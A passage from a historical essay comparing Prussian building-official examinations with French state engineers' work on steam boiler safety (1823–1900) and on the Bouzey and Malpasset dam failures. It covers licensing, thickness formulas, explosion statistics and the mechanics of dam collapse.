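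The minister appointed successful candidates as *Regierungsbaumeister*, or government master builders. Under the rules, they had no claim to lasting paid work until a permanent post came free, and a minister could dismiss anyone who proved unsuitable. Once an official had served five years, the minister could make the appointment irrevocable, and from then on only disciplinary proceedings could remove the official.

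Prussia judged its candidates thoroughly. The home project tested sustained design work, the supervised papers made it harder to pass off somebody else's drawings, and the log and reports covered a candidate's work on real sites. The examiners in Berlin had not trained him. But the ministry admitted only as many candidates to state careers as it needed, so a rejected applicant was not necessarily a weak engineer. The proof of means also shut out capable people without money.

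### An examination that was not a licence

Under the Prussian route of 1906, a candidate earned a diploma, worked for three years and then took an examination that drew on practice. On paper this looks much like the later American route, in which four years of work come between two examinations. Germany therefore did examine engineers individually and at length.

The 1906 rules set the conditions for appointment as a building official in the higher state service. Unlike a licensing law, they did not forbid anyone to design a private bridge or factory. An engineer who failed twice could not continue in a state career but could still work for a firm.

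Passing could still help an engineer in private practice. Where it had room, the ministry also trained people who had no prospect of a state post, only so that they could take the examination. The minister could make them Regierungsbaumeister too, and they kept the title in private life, followed by "a. D." (*außer Dienst*, out of service). Anyone else who passed could call themselves a "state-examined master builder". This is certification rather than licensure on the scale Hur and colleagues use for American occupations.

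Prussia had not always left private builders so free. The rules of 1831 had a separate track for students who wanted to build privately. They had to have served an apprenticeship as a builder or millwright, and a statutory examining committee had to have found them fit to run their own business. That comes close to a licence, though for master craftsmen rather than engineers. The state also controlled private buildings through the *Baupolizei*, the building inspectorate, which applied local building regulations to every project, whoever had designed it.

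### Complaints about the system

In the 1860s Prussian building officials still had to master both architecture and engineering, and architects objected that one examination covered too much. In 1867 K. E. O. Fritsch, who edited the weekly paper of the Berlin architects' association, attacked the state's highest building authority for voting by a large majority to keep the requirement. He argued that it might have made sense when both fields were small, but that industry had advanced by dividing labour, and Prussia was now alone among the great nations of Europe in requiring both. By 1906 the rules set separate training and examinations for building, waterways and roads, railways, and machinery.

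A second complaint was that the system bred uniformity. In 1890 Fritsch blamed Schinkel's successors for an artistic standstill. Nägelke and Welzbacher describe how training at the Berlin school shaped the administration's staff over several generations and gave state buildings a common style. The administration's officials were also reluctant to let outsiders compete with them. An 1890 survey of architectural competitions held since 1868 found that the city of Berlin had announced none. Its author thought it natural that state building officials wanted to do the work themselves.

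Paperwork was the most common grievance. In 1845 the radical journalist Karl Heinzen called the Prussian bureaucracy a corset that squeezed everything and said it would never simplify itself, because that would make it less indispensable. The building administration's record partly supports him. A reorganisation in 1852 cut the number of local building officials from 327 to 279, but three years later the minister had to issue a decree against excessive writing, partly because courts and tax offices kept asking for detailed estimates before anyone had settled the plans or found the money. Nägelke and Welzbacher warn that many such attacks on bureaucracy are clichés, but they conclude that the building administration never reached its own goals of economy and reform.

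Even Schinkel, who rose to the top of the administration, wrote to his minister in 1821 that official duties were tearing him apart and taking time from the artistic work he was meant for. The examinations were good at identifying reliable officials, but gifted designers then had to spend much of their time in these posts checking other people's plans.

Technical officials also resented the higher standing of lawyers in the administration. Christian Peter Wilhelm Beuth, who directed the Berlin school from 1831 to 1845, had studied law and administration and had spent only half a year at the Bauakademie, attending lectures on architectural ornament. A royal decree of 1886 partly addressed the complaint by giving the Regierungsbauführer the same rank as *Referendare*, trainee lawyers in state service. The decree did not settle who would head the authorities in which these beginners later worked.

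### The technical Referendariat today

German building officials still train in this way, in a preparatory service now called the technical *Referendariat*, a word shared with lawyers' training. Graduates spend two years as salaried temporary civil servants with the title of Baureferendar. For federal posts, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Bau- und Wohnungswesen's *Verordnung über die Laufbahn, Ausbildung und Prüfung für den höheren technischen Verwaltungsdienst* (2004) covers building, civil engineering, railways, mechanical and electrical engineering, and aviation. Trainees still hand in a log for checking every month. They finish with the *Große Staatsprüfung*, the great state examination, which consists of a project done at home, papers written under supervision and an oral, as in 1906. North Rhine-Westphalia's 2021 ordinance, published in its law gazette, GV. NRW. (2021), keeps the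 same three parts.

The emphasis has shifted from engineering towards law and management. *Das technische Referendariat* (2023), a position paper by the federal chamber of architects (Bundesarchitektenkammer), compares the service to a second master's degree in administration. A trainee in municipal engineering spends 17 weeks on each of four areas: transport and city infrastructure; water and waste; preparing and carrying out public works; and planning, building and environmental law. Another 24 weeks go to courses and examinations. Those who pass may call themselves *Bauassessor*.

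Few people take this route. The chamber counts about 250 examinations a year and some 450 trainees in all technical fields, and the numbers are falling. Hesse receives about five applications for each of its 30 places, while Baden-Württemberg and Saxony-Anhalt struggle to find suitable candidates. The chamber wants more places, so it has reason to stress the shortage, but it also reports that some fully trained assessors leave for private firms.

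The Prussian ministry could keep candidates waiting for a post, but employers now have to compete for them. Most states guarantee a job to those who pass, according to the chamber. Stadt Hamburg (2025) advertised four places for civil engineers, starting in April 2026, and told applicants that it trained only as many as it needed and that those who passed would have a good chance of a permanent post.

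## French state engineers and steam boiler safety, 1823 to 1900

Prussia examined the officials who designed and checked its own buildings. Steam boilers gave state engineers a different kind of work, because private firms made them and private factories ran them. In France, the Corps des Mines began vouching for boilers in 1823. According to the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, a background paper for the World Bank, boilers had not yet caused an accident in the country.

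A boiler under pressure holds water well above its normal boiling point. If the shell breaks, much of that water turns to steam at once and can wreck the surrounding building. The low-pressure boilers of the eighteenth century seldom exploded. High-pressure boilers, which reached France in 1815, used far less coal for the same work but were much more dangerous. French rules set the boundary between low and high pressure at two atmospheres, twice normal air pressure.

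### Why France could regulate first

Fressoz argues that France could set boiler standards early because its industry lagged behind Britain's. France had only about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s, so the government could write its rules before most French boilers existed. Britain already had thousands of engines in 1817, when Parliament rejected a bill to set a safety standard for steamboat boilers. In Fressoz's view, imposing a standard on existing boilers would have been impractical, and exempting them would have given their owners an unfair advantage over newcomers.

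British owners also objected on principle, saying that inspectors had no business on private property, that advances in engineering would soon make any standard obsolete, and that nobody had a stronger reason to prevent an explosion than the man whose factory it would destroy. Parliament consulted members of the Royal Society, who admitted that they knew little about practice. French academicians had no more practical experience, but their government believed that applied mathematics could be used to find the best design. The guilds that had once defined good workmanship no longer existed, and no established trade had authority over these new machines.

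France began, however, with a ban, which Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, traces to reports in the Paris press of explosions in Britain and the United States. In March 1822 the interior minister, Corbière, prohibited high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any dwelling, which in effect kept them out of cities. The Paris health council, a firm defender of industry, refused to apply the decision. It pointed out that high pressure doubled or tripled an engine's efficiency and so reduced both smoke and the coal bill. It also saw that the ban threatened every steam engine, because anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by adding weight to its safety valve, a weighted lid that lifts when the steam pushes too hard.

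In July 1822 the council authorised one boiler after its owner promised to keep the pressure below two atmospheres. The prefect of police refused to rely on promises, since nobody could watch the stoker all day, and insisted that the construction of the apparatus had to ensure safety. The minister withdrew his ban and asked the Academy of Sciences for a report.

The Academy's commission included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the physicist André-Marie Ampère and Gaspard de Prony, director of the École des Ponts et Chaussées. In April 1823 it proposed a second safety valve, locked out of the stoker's reach, and metal plates that would melt if the steam became too hot. A British parliamentary committee had already suggested the locked valve in 1817, and the Paris health council had suggested the plates in 1819 after a pressure cooker exploded. Both devices limited what the stoker could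 do, because the commission assumed that stokers caused most accidents.

Fressoz finds that the rules were also meant to make dangerous machines acceptable in cities. He sees this most clearly in the gas industry. In the early 1820s the engineer Antoine Pauwels built a gasometer, or gas storage tank, in central Paris that was ten times the size of London's largest. Wealthy neighbours wanted it removed. The Academy modelled several of its precautions on Pauwels's own plant, and the rules of 1824 set no limit on size, so manufacturers could build equally large gasometers in every French city.

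### What the mining engineer did

The royal ordinance of 29 October 1823, printed in the mining administration's journal *Annales des Mines* as *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*, required owners of high-pressure steam engines to obtain official authorisation and declare a normal working pressure, which they could not then exceed. The boiler needed a room at least 27 times its volume, with large windows that opened outwards. Nobody could live or work above the room, and a wall at least a metre thick had to separate it from neighbouring houses and other workshops.

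The ordinance made mining engineers responsible for testing and inspection in the départements where they were resident. Elsewhere, engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées did this work. A central commission on steam engines at the interior ministry dealt with the subject nationally.

Annales des Mines' *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*, issued in May 1825, explains how the engineer was to carry out a test. The manufacturer applied to the prefect, the government's representative in the département, who passed the request on. The engineer first checked that either of the two safety valves could release the steam by itself. The stoker had access to one valve, while the other was under a locked grille to which the head of the works kept the key.

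The engineer then checked the two fusible plates, discs of lead, tin and bismuth fitted into the top of the boiler. The first had to give way at 10°C above the normal temperature of the steam and the second, twice as wide as a valve, at 20°C above it. He tested the alloy himself or checked that a colleague had already stamped it. If the plates were made on the spot, he watched the casting and marked each one with its temperature. He had to look for the temperature at which the metal softened enough to yield, which is slightly below the temperature at which it melts completely.

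To choose the right alloy, the engineer had to know how hot steam is at each pressure. A circular of 1825, Annales des Mines' *Machines à vapeur à haute pression*, informed prefects that the rules had required exact and repeated experiments and the Academy's help. The Academy's table put steam at five atmospheres at 154°C, so the plates on such a boiler had to soften at 164°C and 174°C, which the table equated to roughly 6.5 atmospheres and a little over 8. The government had also asked the Academy to establish the relation between temperature and pressure up to 24 atmospheres. For that work, the physicists ran a 20-metre glass tube up the tower of a Paris school because they did not trust a spring gauge.

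With the plates in place, workmen overloaded the valves, filled the boiler with water and pumped it up to five times its working pressure. This was fairly safe because a boiler full of cold water does not explode when it fails. If the boiler held, the engineer had them screw on a copper plaque from the Paris mint showing the boiler's permitted pressure. They filed the screw heads flat so that nobody could turn them, and he had each one punched with a fleur-de-lis.

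Engineers did these tests where the boilers were made, which concentrated the work in a few départements. Elsewhere the local engineer compared the stamps with official impressions. He also had to visit each boiler at least once a year and call for the retirement of any that age or damage had made dangerous. An owner who broke the rules risked the closure of his works, as well as penalties and damages in court.

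Steamboats had stricter supervision. Under an ordinance of April 1823, a commission chaired by a state engineer visited them every quarter, and a boat could not enter service until the prefect had approved the commission's report.

### The thickness formula of 1828

The fivefold test caused trouble. Iron and copper stretch under load, and a load too close to their breaking point damages them permanently. The test could therefore weaken a boiler that passed it. An ordinance of 7 May 1828 cut the test to three times the working pressure for wrought iron and copper and left it at five for cast iron. The administration feared that manufacturers would respond with thinner plates, so in July it issued a rule for thickness, which the Annales des Mines printed with its derivation:

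t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

In the formula t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3, t is the plate thickness in millimetres, d the inside diameter of the boiler in centimetres, and n the working pressure in atmospheres. The formula uses n − 1 because the air outside pushes back with one atmosphere. For a boiler 1 metre wide at 5 atmospheres, 0.018 × 100 × 4 gives 7.2, and adding 3 gives 10.2 millimetres, the figure in the official table. An engineer could refuse a boiler that was too thin even if it would have survived the pressure test.

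The derivation starts from a cylinder about to split lengthways. The steam pushes its two halves apart, and the iron on both sides holds them together. At breaking point, the wall thickness is t = Pd/2s, where P is the net pressure, d is the diameter and s is the pull that a square centimetre of iron can bear. The engineers multiplied this thickness by three to cover the test pressure, and by three again so that the test would never strain the iron beyond a third of its strength, giving a total factor of nine.

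They set the strength of the iron at 2,582.5 kilograms per square centimetre, although most engineers assumed about 3,000 and their own trials on excellent plate had averaged nearly 3,936. They then added 3 millimetres for wear, heat and the bending of the plates, since a boiler at very low pressure would otherwise have needed almost no metal. According to the note, they chose these values so that the results would match good manufacturers' existing practice as closely as possible.

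Fressoz says that, as far as he knows, this was the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object. Although the law was new, the engineers had taken much of its content from the workshops. This partly answers the British complaint that academic standards ignored practice. It also means that the formula forced careless manufacturers to copy careful ones but did little to improve on what the careful ones already did.

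The safety margin was large. The 7.2 millimetres in the example allow for nine times the net working pressure, and the extra 3 millimetres raise that to nearly 13 when the boiler is new, if its seams are as strong as its plates. Fressoz puts the French safety factor at ten, against the five that a leading British association recommended in the 1850s. He considers the extra metal central to the French approach. The administration did not plan to watch a boiler closely as it aged, so it required enough iron at the start to withstand years of wear.

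The rule also limited what manufacturers could build. Very thick plates deteriorated in the fire, so the instruction set a maximum of 14 millimetres. A boiler for 8 atmospheres could therefore be no more than about 87 centimetres wide.

### Inspection in practice

Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for Haut-Rhin, an industrial département in Alsace, reported that only 4 of its 20 high-pressure boilers had fusible plates. Breaches were so common that judges would not convict an owner merely for ignoring the ordinance.

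Some of the resistance came from people who knew boilers well. The Société Industrielle de Mulhouse, an association of Alsatian manufacturers, refused to apply the 1828 rules strictly because it thought them dangerous. Safety valves tend to stick, and a stoker could not check a locked one. A steam engine manual published in 1830 by the École Centrale, a private engineering school in Paris, complained that mining engineers knew little about boilers. It objected mainly that compliance gave owners legal protection, although poor maintenance caused most accidents.

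The yearly visit did little about poor maintenance. The administration conceded in its 1828 instruction that the only way to be sure of a boiler's condition was to repeat the pressure test. Fressoz writes that in practice the engineer looked at the outside of the boiler and checked that it had the required devices. Engineers also had too little time to do more, since France had around 25,000 boilers in the 1860s, an average of roughly 280 per département, and the industrial départements had far more.

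After a boiler explosion, a French state engineer collected statements and fragments of metal, looked for one of four recognised causes (an overloaded valve, low water, faulty construction or worn plates), and reported to his superiors. Of 58 explosions between 1827 and 1848, the reports left four unexplained. In Britain, the only inquiry before the 1880s was a coroner's inquest, held only when somebody had died. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes juries with no technical knowledge who almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. When an Oxford jury asked for a scientific investigation in 1869, the coroner replied that he had no authority to pay for one.

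The French reports had their own bias. State engineers blamed stokers for about a third of the explosions, while British boiler inspectors in the 1850s blamed workers for about one in ten. Fressoz attributes the gap to the engineers' responsibility for supervising the boilers in their département. An explosion reflected badly on them, so they had an interest in finding that the stoker had been drunk or asleep. Some reports discussed the dead man's way of life. The central commission in Paris provided some check by occasionally rejecting such conclusions.

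British insurers had an interest too, as Fressoz himself notes, because owners bought more insurance if the law held them responsible. The British figure is therefore no more neutral than the French one. In most of the cases, the French engineers also blamed construction or maintenance, for which owners were responsible, so their reports did not simply protect industry.

### The British inspectors

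The engineer William Fairbairn and a group of manufacturers founded the Manchester Steam Users' Association in 1854. They feared the government would impose French-style standards if they did not deal with explosions themselves. Fairbairn, who had studied how metal weakens under repeated loads, cared more about the quality of the iron than its thickness. He also opposed insurance because he thought it would make owners careless. Instead, his association sent a qualified engineer to each member five times a year and gave advice on saving coal. It never attracted many members and still covered fewer than 2,000 boilers in the 1860s.

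In 1859 its chief engineer left to start an insurance company with a London insurer. By 1865 the new firm covered more than 10,000 boilers, and by the 1880s it and its competitors insured about half of all the boilers in Britain. Fairbairn's fear of carelessness proved largely unfounded because the insurers inspected so much. The Steam Boiler Insurance Company charged 17 shillings a year for inspecting a boiler and 3 shillings for insuring it. Its inspectors made five visits a year and went inside the boiler on one of them. They tracked corrosion and proposed repairs. Premiums depended mainly on the boiler's age.

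According to Fressoz, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in France in the 1860s, and the rate in Britain was about the same. The rate for British boilers inspected by insurers was about 2 in 10,000. This is the best evidence that the state engineers did worse than the insurers' inspectors.

Fressoz warns that the British rates are uncertain, because nobody counted the boilers. Insurers' estimates for the 1860s range from 80,000 to 90,000. Bartrip counted 483 explosions in that decade, which gives a rate of roughly 5.4 to 6 a year per 10,000 boilers, close to Fressoz's figure. The uncertainty therefore matters less for the overall British rate than for the comparison between insured and uninsured boilers. Careful owners were probably more willing to pay for inspection, and their boilers would have exploded less often anyway. The figures on the insurers' success also come from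 the insurers themselves.

Two facts still support Fressoz. The British explosion rate fell from the 1870s as insurance spread, and the insurers repeatedly inspected the insides of old boilers, which the French rules neglected. French engineers would have needed a much larger corps to make five visits a year.

The effect of the French standards in their strict early form is harder to judge, because Fressoz's yearly comparison begins in 1864, the last year before the government relaxed them. From 1827 to 1848, 58 explosions were recorded, fewer than three a year, when French industry had about 3,000 steam engines. That is about 9 a year per 10,000 engines, higher than the rate in the 1860s. The calculation is crude, because some engines had several boilers and the number of engines was growing throughout, but it gives no reason to think that the early decades were unusually safe.

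### The decree of 1865 and the owners' associations

French manufacturers had long argued that the thickness rule raised prices and discouraged better iron, because boilermakers could not use thinner plate even if it was stronger. In January 1865 the government accepted this argument and abolished the thickness requirement, along with the mining engineers' annual visits. It still required a second safety valve and a water-level indicator. The Ministère des Travaux publics' *Circulaire du 03/12/26 relative à l'application du décret du 2 avril 1926* (1926) describes the decrees of 1865, 1880 and 1907 as a system of total abstention on how manufacturers built boilers, apart from the pressure test that boilers still had to pass.

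Fressoz doubts that the old rules did the economic harm manufacturers claimed. At an official inquiry in 1860, French boilermakers said that British rivals undercut them by 30 to 40 per cent. They blamed the higher price of coal, iron and copper in France and Britain's larger, better-equipped workshops. They did not mention safety rules as a cause. France had fewer engines than Britain mainly because its coal cost more and it had less industry.

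Fressoz credits the standards with some innovation. The thickness rule penalised wide boilers, which seems to have encouraged Julien Belleville to develop a boiler after 1850 that heated water in narrow tubes. Belleville advertised it as explosion-proof, and in the 1890s the Royal Navy fitted it to its cruisers. The need to set a standard also drew leading physicists into the study of steam. But Fressoz gives the rules most credit for imposing a minimum level of safety from the start. His strongest example is gas. Around 1820 some British gasworks stored gas in old beer barrels, and London did not set up a board to oversee gas safety until 1872, about fifty years after France first regulated gas.

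The Mulhouse manufacturers who had resisted the valve rule founded an association of steam engine owners in 1865, modelled on the one in Manchester. A decree of 1880 required an annual inspection of every boiler, inside and out. This was more thorough than the old state visit, but the decree did not specify who should carry it out. Owners set up eleven associations between 1870 and 1900 to provide inspectors. By the early twentieth century these covered about 30 per cent of France's 100,000 boilers, so most owners had to arrange the annual inspection another way.

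The state had stopped vouching for the condition of each boiler in use and relied on the owner and whoever the owner paid. Fressoz concludes that by the end of the nineteenth century the French system had converged on the British one. The Corps des Mines kept a smaller role in boiler safety, and in 1926 its engineers still investigated every steam accident that killed or injured someone.

### Explosion rates from 1882 to 1892

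Fressoz's figures for 1882 to 1892 show how four countries compared after this change:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |

France and Britain had almost the same rate of explosions, but a French explosion killed about twice as many people on average. Part of the difference may come from the records. If British insurers recorded small failures that French engineers never heard of, the French records understate the explosion rate more than the number of deaths, because deaths are harder to overlook. Fressoz also mentions the *locomobiles*, mobile steam engines that threshed grain in French fields with less supervision than factory boilers got.

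The French figures in this table come from a period when state engineers no longer visited boilers every year, so they don't measure how well the corps inspected boilers. The British average also covers a wide range of explosion rates. If insured boilers still exploded at the 1860s rate of 2 per 10,000 and made up half the total, the uninsured half must have exploded at a rate of nearly 8 per 10,000. Fressoz also concludes, in general terms, that an uninsured British boiler was more dangerous than the average French one. A national standard brought the worst boilers up to a minimum, while voluntary inspection protected only the owners who paid for it and the people near their boilers.

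The United States had no safety standards for most of its boilers on land, and the Hartford company, which offered inspection and insurance from 1867, attracted too few customers to reduce the risk as British insurers had. Many American boilers ran in remote sawmills with cheap machinery. The first state licensing law for engineers came fifteen years after this table ends, so the American rate shows the danger of unregulated boilers and is not evidence for or against licensing.

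Germany had the lowest rates of all, with about as many boilers as the United States. Fressoz does not describe how Germans inspected their boilers, so his comparison does not show whether state officials, private inspectors or better-built machines were responsible. It does show that lower rates were possible than Britain achieved with its insurers or France with its standards.

When France recovered Alsace and part of Lorraine after the First World War, a German ordinance of 1910 still governed boilers in these territories, which Germany had annexed in 1871. In a circular of 1926, the French ministry called some of these local rules judicious and worth extending to the whole country. The new decree banned cast iron for most boiler parts, but the ministry stopped short of the detailed construction rules that some foreign countries had. It preferred to keep what it called the liberal system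 of the French tradition, although a century earlier France had been the country with a legal formula for boiler plate thickness.

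## Two dam failures, Bouzey in 1895 and Malpasset in 1959

French state engineers inspected boilers built by others, but they designed many dams themselves, reviewed each other's plans and ran the reservoirs. One of these dams, at Bouzey in eastern France, broke in 1895 and drowned 85 people. In 1959 a dam at Malpasset, near the Mediterranean coast, failed and killed 423. Its designer had left the civil service for private practice, but state engineers supervised the dam and decided when to open its valve.

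### Bouzey from 1876 to 1895

France lost its north–south route along the Moselle and the Rhine in the war of 1870–71, and the state built the Canal de l'Est to replace it. The canal's highest stretch, near Épinal, needed a reservoir, which the Bouzey dam formed. *The Failure of the Bouzey Dam in 1895* (Smith 1994) traces the dam's history from 1876, when engineers began designing it. It was a gravity dam, a masonry wall that holds back water by its own weight, about 22 metres high and 525 metres long.

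The first plan was for about 20 metres of water. Raising a dam slightly can greatly increase the reservoir's capacity, and in September 1880 the minister of public works let the canal's engineers add 2 metres. The corps's advisory council, the Conseil général des ponts et chaussées, had not approved the change. It doubted that canal traffic needed so much water yet, and questioned whether the dam should have to hold back that much at first.

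The reservoir began to fill in 1881, and the dam leaked from the start. On 14 March 1884, with the water 19.4 metres deep, 135 metres of the wall slid forward by up to 35 centimetres. The water rose another 20 centimetres, and the dam stayed in use for more than 18 months while 232 litres a second poured through the cracks. Smith thinks that engineers cannot have decided to keep the dam in use and that the decision must reflect the canal's need for water. He cites no document to prove this, and the corps was itself responsible for the state's canals.

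When engineers drained the reservoir in the autumn of 1885, they found that water had soaked the fissured rock under the dam to a depth of 2 or 3 metres. After four years of investigation and argument, they built a massive masonry support against the foot of the wall, sealed the wall's base on the water side and drained the foundation. They rejected a proposal to add a row of tall buttresses like those at two older canal dams, and they did not strengthen the upper half of the wall.

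The engineers began refilling the Bouzey reservoir in November 1889, and within six months the water was half a metre below its maximum level. They tracked how far the wall bent with a theodolite, a surveyor's instrument for measuring angles, but in 1893 they switched to simply sighting along pegs. After the hard winter of 1894–95 they also removed the gauge that measured water pressure under the dam, because ice kept damaging it. Several people later claimed to have seen the wall bulging.

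Early on 27 April 1895 a workman named Thiriat stopped on the Bouzey dam to talk to a mason below. The wall began to break up as they spoke, and Thiriat jumped over a 10-centimetre crack to reach safety. The mason was the first to die. The top 10 metres of the wall collapsed over a length of 180 metres, all of it above the repairs.

### How the wall broke

To see why the wall broke near the top, picture a slice of it one metre long, cut horizontally 10 metres below the water surface. The masonry above presses down on the cut and the water pushes sideways. Together they make a single slanting thrust, which crosses the cut at some point. If it crosses in the centre, the pressure is even. As the crossing point moves towards the dry face, pressure rises there and falls at the wet face. With W for the weight above, b for the thickness of the wall and e for the distance of the thrust from the centre,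 the pressures at the two edges are:

(W/b) × (1 ± 6e/b)

The pressure at the wet edge reaches zero when e is one-sixth of b, which is where the thrust leaves the middle third of the wall. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative pressure, meaning that the wet side is in tension and only the mortar holds it together. Designers who follow the middle-third rule therefore shape the wall to keep the thrust within the middle third. The Scottish engineer William Rankine insisted on this in an 1872 report on a dam in India.

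At Bouzey the wall was about 5.3 metres thick at this level. Smith calculates a tension of 1.4 kilograms per square centimetre at the wet face when the reservoir was full. From his figures, the thrust crossed about 1.1 metres from the dry face, outside the middle third, which began nearly 1.8 metres from that face. The stone and the mortar could each probably have stood that much tension, but the bond between them was very poor, and the joint opened.

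A crack 2 metres deep would relieve the tension and leave 3.3 metres of wall to carry the load. If the crack had stayed dry, the wall would have survived, because the highest pressure would have risen only to 5.9 kilograms per square centimetre, well within what the masonry could bear.

Water at a depth of 10 metres presses with 10 tonnes on every square metre, so in a crack reaching 2 metres into the wall it pushes up with 20 tonnes on each metre of the wall's length. The masonry above weighed about 97 tonnes per metre of length, so this upward push, called uplift, cancelled about a fifth of the weight holding the wall down. It also acted near the wet face, where it had the most leverage to tip the wall over. Smith calculated that the tension at the tip of the crack was now 3.8, nearly three times the tension that had opened it.

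| State of the wall 10 metres down | Thickness carrying load | Stress at the wet end of that thickness (kg/cm²) | Stress at the dry face (kg/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncracked | 5.3 m | 1.4 tension | about 5 compression |
| Cracked, no water in the crack | 3.3 m | 0 | 5.9 compression |
| Cracked, water in the crack | 3.3 m | 3.8 tension | about 8 compression |

The crack had to lengthen, which let in more water and increased the uplift again, and nothing in the wall could stop this process once it had started.

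Investigators disagreed at the time about how the Bouzey dam had failed. Two of the three experts appointed to the tribunal of enquiry, and Maurice Lévy, an authority on the theory of elasticity, thought that the wall had sheared, meaning that the upper part slid off the lower. Smith accepts that the last strip of masonry probably sheared, but he argues that tension and uplift had already cut through the rest. Sajedi (2025), in *130th Anniversary of the Bouzey Dam Failure*, also blames horizontal cracks and uplift. Smith suggests that the wall lasted as long as it did because neighbouring sections propped each other up, workmen sometimes gave the leaking face a waterproof coat, and the reservoir was not always full.

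### Why the engineers accepted tension

France led the world in this branch of engineering. In 1853 J. A. T. de Sazilly published the first method for shaping a dam from the stresses inside it, and Émile Delocre used it to design the Furens dam near Saint-Étienne, which opened in 1866. Both men wrote that a designer could disregard the mortar's grip. They assumed it might give way and checked that the rest of the wall could carry the load, as in the second row of the table. This was cautious about the mortar, but it left out the water that would enter the resulting crack.

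The early dams survived this because their designers kept pressures low, which made the walls wide enough to meet the middle-third rule by accident. Later engineers allowed higher pressures to save stone, and their thinner walls lacked that protection. A dam also needs a crest wide enough for a road, and the added weight at the top moves the thrust towards the dry face. When the reservoir is full, the danger is greatest near the crest, where few designers thought to look because the water pressure is low.

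Bouzey's designer apparently used a method that the engineer Bouvier had published in 1875. It gave a better estimate of the highest pressure at the dry face but no figure for the wet face. Léon Langlois, who wrote a book on the failure in 1898, found no mention of tension at the wet face in the 1876 calculations or in those a second set of engineers made for the repairs of 1888–89.

De Sazilly, Delocre and Bouvier all published in the *Annales des Ponts et Chaussées*, the corps's own journal, while Rankine's warning appeared in an English engineering weekly. A French engineer and the colleagues who reviewed his work could easily have learned dam design from the same articles, which may be why the council questioned how much water the dam should hold but, according to Smith, not its shape.

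In 1881 the Habra dam in French Algeria had already failed by the same mechanism as Bouzey, cracking during a flood that overtopped it. Smith finds no evidence that anybody considered Habra in the discussions before or after the Bouzey disaster.

### Who answered for Bouzey

The French press demanded the names of those responsible. A special commission of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées reported the same year, so the corps was investigating a failure in its own field. Smith knows of no source that names the designer. He reports no conviction or disciplinary action, but his subject is the engineering, so someone may still have been punished. According to a press dispatch sent from Paris three days after the disaster, catalogued online as *Dancer Not Unknown*, an inspector of roads and bridges had earlier called the dam dangerous and told villagers to watch for a disaster. But the dispatch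 also put the dead at more than 100, and no other evidence supports the story.

A licence would probably not have screened out Bouzey's designer. He was almost certainly a state engineer who had completed the corps' demanding training. An examiner in 1876 would have tested him on the accepted French theory, which allowed his mistake. Smith warns against judging him by later knowledge, since engineers then had only about a decade of experience with dams of this kind.

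An American-style licence would at least have put the designer's name on the drawings. The risk of losing it might have made him more careful with his arithmetic, but it could not have helped him see that his method left something out.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for what happened after March 1884, when the wall had visibly moved. The ministry that needed the water also employed the engineers who judged whether the dam was safe. By then, an outside authority with the power to order the reservoir emptied would have helped more than any test of the designer's competence.

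### The 1897 circular and the rules of 1923

According to *Les Barrages Hydrauliques* (Mesnager 1928), a lecture by a retired inspector general of the corps, France had no rules for gravity dams until the Bouzey failure. In June 1897 the ministry of agriculture issued a circular on the calculations for such dams. It required engineers to allow for uplift by treating the masonry as lighter than it was. They also had to calculate the greatest pressures on sloping as well as horizontal planes inside the wall, and to check for shear.

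The circular also made Bouvier's method compulsory, even though the method did not calculate the stress at the wet face, where the Bouzey wall had cracked. According to Smith, many engineers also misread the passage on uplift. They thought the pressure of the masonry at the wet face had to exceed the water pressure so that water could not get into a crack, and some built very broad dams as a result.

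The state also protected existing dams. At La Mouche, another reservoir in eastern France, engineers added a concrete wall 2.7 metres thick to the water side of the dam. French engineers still call this type of wall a Lévy mask, after the expert who gave evidence on Bouzey.

The ministry of public works appointed a commission to write fuller rules, which appeared only in October 1923. Lévy had considered it essential that a dam have no tension even if water got inside it, but the commission dropped that condition. Mesnager thought this saved a little money and did nothing for safety. The commission also left out the effect of the foundation because the problem was too hard. Mesnager was studying it in the laboratory of the École des Ponts et Chaussées, and he reported that the foundation disturbed the stresses over nearly half the height of a dam.

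The rules covered only gravity dams. An arch dam is a thin curved wall that transfers the push of the water to the sides of the valley, and it needs between a third and a half as much masonry as a gravity dam. Mesnager wondered whether French engineers built so few arch dams because they feared that the rules would not protect them from liability if they built another type. He had an interest in the matter, since he held a patent on a kind of arch dam, but such a fear is plausible because French boiler owners had earlier found that following the regulations protected them in court.

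### Malpasset and its designer

By the 1950s French engineers were no longer reluctant to build arch dams, largely because of André Coyne. He had studied at the École Polytechnique and the École des Ponts et Chaussées, directed dam building on the upper Dordogne for the state, and headed the state's service for large dams. In 1947 he left to found a consulting firm. He designed 70 dams in 14 countries and was president of the International Commission on Large Dams. He also taught dam design at the École des Ponts.

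Coyne's client at Malpasset was the Var département, which wanted water for its growing coastal towns and their farms. According to Duffaut and Larouzée (2019), in *Geology, Engineering and Humanities*, Coyne replaced an earlier plan for a gravity dam with an arch dam 200 metres downstream that would be cheaper and hold more water. It stood 65 metres above its foundation and was only 1.5 metres thick at its thinnest.

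The project's geologist, Georges Corroy of the University of Marseille, knew the region but had never worked on a dam. He had studied whether the reservoir would leak. Coyne's firm consulted him about moving the dam only by letter, and he agreed without going back to examine the new site. The project spent 8 million of the 27 million francs set aside for geological surveys. When the builders dug the foundations, they found badly weakened rock on the left bank but did nothing to strengthen it.

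Corroy told the court in 1964 that Coyne had "subjugated" him and that he had left decisions about deeper investigation to the famous engineer. When a local newspaper printed alarming claims about the dam in 1957, the mayor of Fréjus, the town downstream, replied by listing Coyne's achievements. Yet Coyne had taught his students that a dam consists of the wall and the ground that holds it, and that the ground is more important, though nobody notices it.

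### Supervision by two state corps

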